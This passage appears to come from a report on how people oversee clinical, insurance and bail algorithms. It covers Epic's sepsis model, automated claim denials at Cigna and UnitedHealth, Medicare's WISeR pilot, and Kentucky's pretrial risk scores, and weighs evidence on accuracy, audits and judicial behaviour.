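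The point about the threshold addresses only part of the criticism. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would miss even more cases than the 67% it already misses. Changing the threshold also wouldn't change the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. Local tuning might improve the model itself, but a hospital would have to measure the result to know.

Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Survival is a better measure of the combined system than an AUC, though other changes in care could explain the association.

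### What the newer version improved

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can adjust it with their own past data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had replaced the old version. To compare the health systems, they used the threshold at each one that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

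| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The old version, which ran silently in the background, had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and did worse than the new one on every measure at all four sites. Among the cases the new version caught, the median alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering a culture.

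The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases varied from 14 to 37, so Michigan would miss many more patients if it copied Emory's setting. The old version's results also varied by hospital, and were worse in those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

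False alarms remained common. At Michigan, 13% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, about the same share as in the 2021 study. The new version caught 60% of cases, though, compared with 33% for the old one. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, whom the model can't score reliably. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases.

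The figures also depend on whether researchers score the model once per patient or once per prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many studies score it once per patient. But a nurse has to decide what to do from the current score, without knowing how high it will go later. When Wong and colleagues judged each score at Michigan by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.75.

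Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but those that remained would be no more accurate. Wong and colleagues suggest that bedside checks by nurses and team discussions could help separate real cases from false alarms. Their study was not designed to show whether the new version reduced deaths.

In August 2025, four years after the Michigan result, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Some of those still using the old version may have found that it works well enough for their patients, since its AUC in independent tests has ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, but they would need a local test to know that.

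### How many hospitals test their models

In a January 2025 *Health Affairs* study, Paige Nong and colleagues examined local testing of predictive models by US hospitals. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, about 65% of hospitals used such models. Of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Local testing was more common among hospitals that built their own tools, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

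Newer results come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal brief based on the American Hospital Association's surveys. By 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive models built into their record systems. The table covers those hospitals.

| Type of check | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Some or few models, 2024 |
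|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 11% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 17% |
| Monitoring after introduction | not asked | 58% | 20% |

Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) analysed the same 2024 survey in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* and got slightly lower figures. About 47% of hospitals did all three checks on most or all of their models, and a third did none of them that consistently.

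These figures probably overstate how closely hospitals watch their models. Only about half of hospitals responded, and a hospital could report an evaluation without giving the result. Respondents, typically chief information officers, often didn't know what their hospital did; 18% answered "don't know" about monitoring and 21% about bias.

Responsibility for evaluation was usually shared. Two-thirds of hospitals named a committee or task force for predictive AI, 60% named department leaders, 55% a senior executive and 41% IT staff. Three-quarters named more than one option, and 3% named none.

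### Why a figure can change nothing

One explanation is that acting on the figure is nobody's job. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) draws on interviews with 21 clinicians, computer scientists, and informatics and legal experts. Most interviewees described monitoring as improvised, and many maintenance tasks belonged to no one. One recalled a laboratory system that had produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

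Nearly every hospital in the survey named someone accountable for evaluation, which seems to contradict this explanation, but that person may lack the authority to retune a model or switch it off. Chang and colleagues compare the shared arrangement to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check a model. The hospital arrangement could also lead each group to leave the decision to another, but that is conjecture. The interviews support the general explanation, though the interviewees were a small group with academic ties, recruited partly through personal contacts.

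Another explanation is that each figure describes either the model or the clinician, not the two working together. A manager can't tell from an AUC of 0.63 whether staff ignore the alerts or use them to treat a few patients earlier, or from an override rate whether a patient came to harm. The studies of both tools show this limitation. It could plausibly stop managers from acting, but none of this evidence tests whether it does.

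The true outcome may also be known late or never. Sepsis is often certain only in retrospect, and researchers disagree about how to identify it in records. Wong and colleagues counted a case only if the patient had received a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis both the doctors and the model missed didn't count if they never got that care. An alert can also prompt doctors to order the culture and antibiotics that make a patient count as a case, which would make the model look better than it is. The rate of sepsis didn't change after the new version was introduced, so this effect was probably small.

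Someone has to read the chart to judge each override of a drug alert, and *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered only 3.3% of the overrides in its three years of data. This well-documented difficulty in establishing outcomes helps to explain why many hospitals have no local figures. It can't explain why an organisation would ignore a published result, since the Michigan researchers had already done the work.

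Testing is more common in richer hospitals, which is some evidence that cost also matters, though these hospitals may differ in other ways. Switching a tool off also means losing its alerts. The four health systems that adopted the new sepsis model depended on the alerts for patient care, so they could not first run both versions silently. None of this evidence measures how much staff time it would take to act on a poor result.

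A hospital might also avoid measuring a tool because the result would document a risk. Owens and colleagues argue that hospitals have an incentive to remain ignorant, since courts don't always hold them liable for harm they say they knew nothing about. The study did not measure whether fear of liability changed any hospital's decision, so this explanation for unused figures is conjecture. Interviewees described another motive more directly, saying that institutions adopted models despite known problems because they feared being "left behind". Removing a drug warning could also create a legal risk if a patient later suffered the harm it described.

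### What official bodies ask for

American hospitals have more advice than firm requirements on monitoring. In its September 2025 brief, the federal health technology office refers hospitals to a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and to the office's own guides on the safety of electronic records. The 2026 review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* lists monitoring after deployment as one of four critical gaps in American regulation.

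According to the review, only 58.1% of hospitals monitored their models in 2024. In the federal brief, that figure matches the share of hospitals that monitored all or most of their models, and a further 20% monitored some or few. The review also gives an example of why one check is not enough. A model that diagnosed COVID-19 had an AUC of about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use, but it varied between 0.66 and 0.74 within that period, so a hospital that tested it once could have recorded either number. An interviewee in Owens and colleagues' study said that an annual check had been the first goal because there had been no monitoring five years earlier.

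Other guidance often calls for monitoring too. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* found that 16 of 19 governance frameworks emphasised it, and two national frameworks proposed a system to track the safety of medical AI across the country. But *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, which examined existing reviews, found little mature evidence from systems in routine care on how to monitor them well. The American Hospital Association (2026) is again asking hospitals about their use of AI. Its earlier results cover whether hospitals evaluate their models, but not how many changed or withdrew one as a result.

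## Health insurers: doctors who sign off automated denials

Hospital doctors override most of the drug warnings they see, but some doctors who work for health insurers have accepted nearly every denial a computer proposed. American insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary. Many states require a doctor to review the case first, so insurers employ medical directors, who assess claims instead of treating patients. When a medical director signs a denial, the insurer meets the legal requirement for a medical review, but the signature does not show that the doctor read the patient's file.

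### From claim to denial at Cigna

In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated PxDx, a system at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, using internal documents and interviews with former staff. The former staff said the system matched claims against rules and did not use machine learning. Cigna had listed the tests and treatments it accepted for each illness. When a claim arrived for care a patient had already received, the software checked whether the procedure matched the diagnosis. If it did not, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director. The medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening the files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

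Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the same period. Spending five minutes on each would have taken her about five years of full-time work.

If the doctors signed everything, their denials were as accurate as the software's. The investigation did not establish how accurate the software was. It also could not determine how many claims PxDx approved, so the 300,000 denials don't give a denial rate.

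Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that claims with the correct diagnosis codes were approved automatically. It denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. Patients could still receive an unexpected bill.

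The documents also show that Cigna had a financial reason not to open the files. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and then a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars, which was more than paying the claim for a cheap test. Before adding a test for nerve damage to the list, Cigna estimated in 2014 that it would deny more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. An ordinary review would have cost more than that, so the change would save money only if each review cost far less.

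Unlike the hospitals that didn't read their figures, Cigna used some of its own. Each month, it sent medical directors a scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. A doctor who stopped to correct a wrong denial would have looked slower on it.

One patient in the investigation, a physician, received a $350 bill for a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

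ProPublica named several of the doctors who had signed denials, but most of the criticism was directed at the company, as were the legal claims. The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, describes a suit in which two Cigna members accused the insurer of breaking California's rules on fair investigation of claims. Their complaint used the same 1.2-second figure, so it does not independently confirm the reporting. Elish's moral crumple zone does not fit this case well, because the insurer designed the process and received most of the blame.

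### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A more complicated dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates what care patients will need after leaving hospital, including how long they should stay in a nursing facility. UnitedHealth used it in Medicare Advantage, the private plans within Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Becker's reports in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents* that the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth developed the tool, and that the families of two members who had died sued in 2023.

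The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool's predictions to override physicians and cut off care that patients were entitled to. They also allege that naviHealth's staff had targets for keeping stays close to the predicted length. Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* describes a further claim that more than 90% of the denials were reversed when patients appealed. No court has found any of this to be true.

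UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. A spokesperson quoted in the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* said that the tool is a guide for care providers and families, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

Federal law displaced several of the plaintiffs' claims, but the judge let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that UnitedHealth's plan documents said "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The case therefore depends on whether they did. If a medical director signed every denial that the tool's prediction implied, UnitedHealth and the plaintiffs could still dispute whether signing counted as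 making the decision.

Records of how often medical directors departed from the prediction would help settle this. In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce evaluations and pay records for the staff who recommend care, and documents from the internal board that oversees its use of AI. It may keep the source code private. The court did not decide whether nH Predict was used to make coverage decisions.

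The case was still far from a verdict in the second half of 2026. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the court gave the plaintiffs until mid-September to disclose expert evidence supporting a class action. In August, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add the defence that courts should not second-guess prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs want compensation for the denials and for overpaying for their insurance.

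In October 2024, the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published separate evidence that denials rose, in a report on Medicare Advantage insurers. According to the court's summary, UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Mondaq quotes the report's argument that insurers were replacing medical judgement with "a calculation about financial gain".

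The rise in denials is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but the timing alone doesn't show that the tool caused it. UnitedHealth's policies, staff, patients or the requests it received may have changed at the same time. A higher denial rate also doesn't show how many denials were wrong. The court cited the report to explain why older documents and records of government investigations were relevant, and did not rule on whether the denials were justified.

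### Why reversals on appeal mislead

The plaintiffs' 90% figure is based on appealed denials. Patients choose whether to appeal, so these are not a fair sample of all denials. In 2023, Medicare Advantage members appealed 11.7% of denials and won nearly 82% of those appeals, according to Generations' *New CMS WISeR Model Revives Concerns of Prior Authorization and Artificial Intelligence*.

Out of 1,000 denials, that means 117 appeals and about 96 reversals. Nobody looked again at the other 883. Based on the appeals figures alone, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10%, if all 883 were correct, to about 98%, if all 883 were wrong.

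Reversal rates can even rank insurers in the wrong order. Suppose two insurers each deny 1,000 claims, and every appeal reaches the right answer.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 200 | 500 |
| Share of wrong denials that patients appeal | 20% | 4% |
| Share of correct denials that patients appeal | 1% | 4% |
| Appeals | 48 | 40 |
| Reversals | 40 | 20 |
| Reversal rate | 83% | 50% |

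Insurer B makes more than twice as many wrong denials but has a much lower reversal rate. Its patients might be sicker, or their bills might be too small to justify an appeal. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, and a former executive said many people would pay such bills instead.

Appeals don't always reach the right answer either. The patient with the vitamin D deficiency lost his first appeal and won his second. An insurer may also reverse a denial because the doctor sent a missing document, in which case the original decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time.

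A House committee nevertheless drew conclusions about PxDx from reversals. In a letter quoted in a later ProPublica article, it cited a reversal rate of about 80% for denials of prior authorisation, the approval that some plans require before treatment. The committee reasoned that if Cigna's commercial plans had a similar rate, PxDx was making policyholders pay for care that their insurance should have covered. High reversal rates are a good reason to investigate, but they can't show how many patients who never appealed were wrongly denied.

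An auditor could estimate that number by drawing denials at random, whether or not the patient had appealed, and giving the full records to independent clinicians who do not know the original decision. With 400 denials, the estimate would be 20% for insurer A, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, and 50% for insurer B, with a margin of about 5 points. The 400 careful reviews would be a small expense for an insurer that issues 300,000 denials in two months.

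An audit of signed denials leaves out denials that the software proposed and a medical director rejected. To measure how often medical directors correct the software's mistakes, an auditor would have to sample claims when the software marks them for denial, then check what the director did with those marked wrongly. An insurer could also deliberately add wrongly marked claims to the queue, and a doctor who signs 50 denials at a time would miss them all.

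### What the new rules ask of the reviewer

California and Arizona have passed laws on how insurers may deny care, and the federal government has started a pilot, Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), that brings private reviewers and AI into traditional Medicare. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) amended the rules for health plans and insurers. The Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2175*, an official summary of the signed bill, describes a law that took effect on 1 July 2026. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, explains the pilot's procedures.

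| | California SB 1120 | Arizona HB 2175 | WISeR pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Licensed physician or other competent licensed professional | Medical director | Licensed clinician working with the contractor |
| Task before a denial | Consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | Review the denial individually | Confirm that the request fails Medicare's criteria |
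| Minimum review time | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Independence | Software may not supplant professional decisions | Independent medical judgement; no sole reliance on another source | None stated; contractor earns a share of savings |
| Penalties fall on | Health plan or insurer | None stated in the summary | Contractor |

PxDx as ProPublica described it would break California's current law, which requires the reviewer to consider the patient's history. The law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so it applies even if an insurer uses a simple list instead of machine learning. It also covers reviews both before and after treatment. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, but software may still approve care.

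California gives health plans five business days to decide an ordinary request and 72 hours to decide an urgent one. These deadlines protect patients from delay, but they set no minimum time for a review. A doctor who opens each file for 20 seconds may satisfy the wording of the law, and a regulator would find it hard to prove that she had not considered what was in it. When a plan refuses a request, it must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The number allows the treating doctor to question the person who signed the refusal.

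The financial risk falls on the company. California's regulators can fine the plan or insurer for each failure, as a California Assembly analysis of the bill confirms. A wilful violation of the state's health plan act is also a crime. Fines on health plans go to a state fund, so they don't compensate the patient. The law requires plans to review the software's performance periodically and revise it for accuracy. It doesn't specify a random audit of denials, which would be the most direct way to check that accuracy.

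An earlier version of the Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2175* (2025) would have put more of the risk on the reviewer by making it "unprofessional conduct" for a professional to deny a claim without reviewing it individually. That version also banned the use of AI to deny claims on medical grounds. The official summary of the signed law includes neither provision. The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) presents the law as a ban on AI as the final decision-maker, but the summary describes a broader restriction, under which a medical director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any source.

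The word "solely" allows a medical director to read the software's recommendation, look briefly at the file and agree. In the experiments with heart sounds and flawed chatbot advice, physicians examined each case and still accepted many wrong answers, so individual review does not guarantee that the reviewer will catch an error. Requiring independent judgement also does not make the medical director independent of the insurer, which still employs them.

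Medical directors in Arizona have not had to sign written denials of prior authorisation by hand since September 2025, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*. The insurer must instead keep an internal record of who was responsible. A regulator can still trace the decision, but an internal record is less useful to a patient than a name on the letter.

### WISeR: reviewers paid from the savings

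Traditional Medicare had required prior authorisation for only a few services. In January 2026, WISeR extended it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington to services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as spinal steroid injections. Six technology companies, one per state, review the requests with the help of AI. A doctor may treat the patient without submitting a request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

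A clinician must review every refusal. CMS expects a decision within three days, or two if delay could endanger the patient. The treating doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as she likes, and when she does, she can ask to speak to a clinician with expertise in the condition. Unlike California, CMS does not list the reviewer's name among the things a refusal letter must contain.

CMS pays the companies out of the savings. According to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the payment for a refused request starts from Medicare's average spending on that service in the region, which CMS adjusts for a discount, a payment rate and the company's quality score. If the average were $1,000 and the adjustments left the company with 10%, it would earn $100 for a refusal and nothing for an approval.

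CMS has included several safeguards. The company gets only one payment per patient for a given service, bears the cost of every resubmission, and loses the payment if a resubmission or appeal succeeds. But these safeguards depend on someone challenging the refusal, so they have the same weakness as the reversal rate. If the treating doctor gives up, the company keeps its $100 even if the refusal was wrong, unless CMS discovers the mistake.

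CMS's own audits therefore matter a great deal. The agency checks whether decisions match Medicare's criteria, cuts a company's payments for inaccuracy and can remove it from the pilot. CMS does not specify in the methodology whether it picks cases at random. An audit that concentrated on complaints would miss patients who gave up without complaining.

CMS did act on early warning signs. Between January and March 2026, it wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and denial patterns it questioned, according to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026). The letters became public in October through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

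Meanwhile, much of the burden fell on patients, in lost time and pain. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) describes an Oklahoma rancher who spent ten hours on the road for one back injection because he learned only on arrival that he needed approval. In Texas, officials estimated that reviewers approved about 62% of requests on the first try, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the pilot. Reviewers may have approved some of the other requests later, so the final denial rate may be lower than 38%.

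Cohere Health, the company in Texas, claims it uses its technology only to automate approvals, never to deny care. HEALTH CARE un-covered questions this claim, citing the 62% figure. Cigna made a similar claim about PxDx. Even if such a claim is true, a tool that approves the clear cases determines which others reach a clinician, who knows the tool did not approve them. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* doubt that busy clinicians will keep this knowledge from influencing their decisions. Nobody has published a correction rate for WISeR's reviewers that would settle the question.

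Congress has not stopped Medicare's AI prior authorization pilot. The House Appropriations Committee voted to block it in June 2026 (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). In a party-line vote in July, the Senate defeated an attempt to end it (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

The pilot has reduced the use of the services it covers. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a comparison of the six states with the rest of the country over the first six months. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15% relative to the earlier level, and the other services by 19.5%. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. A random audit of refusals would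 answer part of that question, but it would not cover patients whose doctors never made a request because they expected a refusal or a long wait.

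## Bail decisions: judges who receive a risk score

Bail decisions are unusually hard to test, although American courts have used risk scores for years. Another doctor can check a medical director's denial by reading the file, but no file can show whether someone kept in jail before trial would have committed a crime if released.

After an arrest, a judge decides on what conditions the defendant may leave jail before trial. The judge can release defendants on a promise to return to court or demand money first, and those who can't pay stay in jail. Under the law, the judge should set the lowest bail that will bring defendants back to court and keep the public safe. If the judge releases someone by mistake, that person may harm a new victim. A defendant who is detained by mistake loses his liberty and may also be more likely to be convicted.

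### How the score works and what the judge hears

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes the score that Kentucky used from March 2011 to June 2013. The state's pretrial agency fitted a statistical model to its own court records to produce a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. A defendant got 7 points for having another case pending, and 2 each for a prior misdemeanour conviction, a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and lacking a verified local address. A defendant with all four scored 13, a moderate risk. If he also had no verified means of support, he got one more point and became a high risk.

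Within 24 hours of the booking, a pretrial officer phones a judge and describes the defendant and the alleged incident. The officer can give the risk level but not the number of points, so the judge doesn't learn when a moderate-risk defendant is one point short of high risk. The judge decides in a few minutes without seeing the defendant.

Other risk scores work similarly. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) adds up nine factors, with weights based on 750,000 cases. Kentucky adopted it in July 2013, and more than 40 counties use it. COMPAS, a commercial product, has hundreds of inputs.

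The judge keeps full legal authority. A Kentucky law of June 2011 recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, but a judge could override this by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

That law added a recommendation to an existing prediction, and Albright's study depends on the difference between the two. A risk level ranks defendants, but it doesn't determine how many of them to release. The law recommended release without money bail in 90% of cases, while judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants that way. The legislature's cut-off was a policy choice. To match existing practice, it would have set the cut-off at 4 points on the same score instead of 14.

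### Why nobody can check a detention

Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases, releases 700 people and detains 300. Of those released, 105 (15%) miss a court date or get arrested again, which researchers call pretrial misconduct. The other 595 releases were right. Whether the 300 detentions were right depends on what those people would have done if released, which nobody can observe.

| How the judge chose whom to detain | Detained people who would have offended or missed court | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
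|---|---|---|
| No better than at random | 45 of 300 | 640 |
| With some skill | 180 of 300 | 775 |

The court's records would be the same in both rows. They are consistent with a joint accuracy anywhere from 59.5%, if all 300 would have behaved, to 89.5%, if none would have. This is called the selective-labels problem because the judge's decisions determine which cases get a known outcome, or label.

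Ordinary court records provide evidence about only some of a judge's overrides. If she releases a defendant when the score points to detention, his later behaviour is evidence about her choice. If she detains him when the score points to release, there is no such evidence, because nobody sees what he would have done if released. Nobody can therefore calculate her correction rate from these records.

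The people who build scores face the same gap, because they learn from defendants whom earlier judges released. Suppose those judges detained anyone who had threatened a witness, which the checklist does not record. The released defendants would then be safer to release than detained defendants with the same points, so the score would understate the risk of releasing everyone with that total.

### Two ways to recover the missing outcomes

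When a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, each judge gets a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release more defendants than others. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, use these differences to estimate what would happen if release depended only on the risk score.

In an invented example, a judge releases 70% of defendants, and 13% of those released commit misconduct. To compare her decisions with the score, a researcher takes the 70% of defendants with the lowest scores and estimates how many would commit misconduct if all of them were released. No judge released the whole group, so the researcher has to extrapolate. A strict judge released 80% of the group, and 9% of those released committed misconduct. A lenient judge released 95%, and 10.5% of those released did. Extending a straight line through these two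 results to a 100% release rate gives 11%. Using the score alone would therefore have produced a misconduct rate 2 percentage points lower than the first judge's, with the same number of people released.

Holding the release rate fixed matters because a judge who prefers to release fewer people is not necessarily worse at predicting misconduct. The weak point is the line, since misconduct might rise faster among the last few people, whom even lenient judges detain. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with different curves and with a method that gives only upper and lower limits for the people nobody released.

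The other approach is to randomise whether the judge receives the score. We still don't know how accurate the judges' decisions are, but we can measure how much the score changes their accuracy. A hypothetical trial might have 1,000 defendants whose judges receive the score and 1,000 whose judges don't.

| | Released, then misconduct | Released, no misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without the score | 105 | 595 |
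| Judge with the score | 100 | 620 |

Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of people who would behave if released. If 25 more of these people went free in the group with the score, 25 fewer were jailed unnecessarily. That group also had five fewer mistaken releases. The score therefore prevented 30 errors per 1,000 cases, lowering the error rate by 3 percentage points, even though nobody knows how many errors remain.

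### How much scores change what judges do

Albright cites an estimate that jail populations could fall by 42% with no change in crime if an algorithm made the decisions. But judges make the decisions, and Dyevre (2026) concludes in *Man and Machine*, a review of the research, that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

Megan Stevenson was the first to study the effects of Kentucky's 2011 law. She and Jennifer Doleac report in a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, although the risk assessment tools clearly recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants. Judges differed greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations, so a defendant's chance of benefiting depended on the judge.

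The randomised evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where Greiner, Imai and colleagues tested the PSA at first court appearances, when the judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of preliminary data, found that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. That leaves little room for a gain in accuracy, though opposite changes for different defendants could partly explain the small overall effect. With the PSA, the judge did seem more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men rated as risky, which widened an existing gap between the sexes. The analysis found no substantial effect on racial differences.

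The team's later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), compares the judge's decisions, made with and without the PSA, to the PSA's recommendations. The judge went against those recommendations in slightly more than 30% of cases. Some of these overrides may have been corrections, because the early analysis found that the recommendations might be needlessly severe unless a county gives great weight to preventing missed court dates and new crimes.

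A judge who handles cases with and without the score may apply what she learns from it to cases where she doesn't have it, in which case the trial would understate the effect of introducing the PSA. Wang and Baiocchi describe the same problem for doctors. Cash bail also differs from detention, since some people pay and go home.

### Albright's argument about blame

Albright found a much larger effect in Kentucky and attributed most of it to the recommendation, not the score. Judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before the June 2011 law, which did not change how officers calculated it. If a recommendation only informed judges, adding one to a risk level they already knew should have made no difference.

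But it may change what a mistake costs them. If a judge releases someone on her own judgement and he commits a violent crime, she takes the blame. If she was following a recommendation, she can point to the legislature that wrote it. Albright formalises this by comparing two expected costs to the judge:

cost of demanding money = chance of detention × cost to the judge of a detention

cost of releasing without money = chance of misconduct × cost to the judge of a visible mistake

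The judge picks the option with the smaller expected loss to her reputation. Suppose that demanding money bail leads to detention half the time, and that she loses 1 unit of reputation for a detention. Her expected loss from demanding money is then 0.5 units. A defendant has a 15% chance of misconduct, and she would lose 5 units for a visible mistake. Her expected loss from releasing him is 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 units, so she demands money. Now suppose a law recommends release, which reduces the loss from a mistake to 3 units. Her expected loss from releasing him falls to 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 units, so she releases him, even though she still estimates his risk at 15%.

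The selective-labels problem may make a mistaken release more harmful to a judge than a mistaken detention. The public can blame her for what someone did after she released them, but nobody can prove that a person she detained would have behaved. In Albright's model, a defendant's misconduct harms the judge heavily if she released the defendant without money bail, but not at all if she required it, because her caution then looks justified. The model does not specify whether a visible mistake harms her more than a detention does. Albright uses the word "liability", but the model includes only harm to a judge's reputation.

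She also gives anecdotes. In New York City, judges told courts that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail killed someone, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. A recommendation can thus protect officials from blame if they follow it and expose them to blame if they don't, much as mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who missed what the AI had flagged. The system's designers take some of the blame for the operator here, whereas in Elish's moral crumple zone the operator takes the blame for the system.

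### How Albright separates blame from information

Albright used more than 130,000 Kentucky cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Her simplest comparison is between defendants at low or moderate risk, who got the new recommendation, and those at high risk, who did not. Relative to the second group, the first group's rate of release without money rose by about 16 percentage points from a starting rate of 31%, an increase of about 50%. This implies that judges still demanded money or ordered detention in about half of the cases where the law recommended release without money.

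She then looked only at people close to the cut-off, where a single point separates moderate from high risk. People just above it get a different label and are more likely to have a prior felony conviction, and after the law they also lose the recommendation. The first two differences existed before the law, so she subtracted the earlier gap between the two groups from the later one.

| Cut-off | What the judge hears differently | Gap in release without money, before the law | Gap after |
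|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high | Label, plus the recommendation after the law | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Low to moderate | Label only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

At the moderate-to-high cut-off, the gap grew by 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off were released without money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40% on that rate.

Before the law, officers and judges could skip the risk level, but afterwards they had to discuss it. Some of the 6.2 points might therefore come from judges hearing the level for the first time, rather than from the recommendation. People on both sides of the lower cut-off got the same recommendation, so the gap between them can be used to estimate the effect of the level itself. Before the law, that gap was 80% of its later size, which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. After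 allowing for the remaining cases, Albright estimates the effect of the recommendation alone at between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30–40%.

As another check, she looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Their rate of release without money bail also rose, by about 15 percentage points from 66%, although a judge hardly needs a score to see that they are low-risk.

### Where the design might fail

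The score's formula changed in March 2011, so Albright had less than three months of comparable data before the law. Few defendants score high, so the estimate of the earlier gap at the upper cut-off is imprecise. The range of 4.6 to 6.2 points reflects her uncertainty about how often judges had used the levels, but not the statistical error in that estimate.

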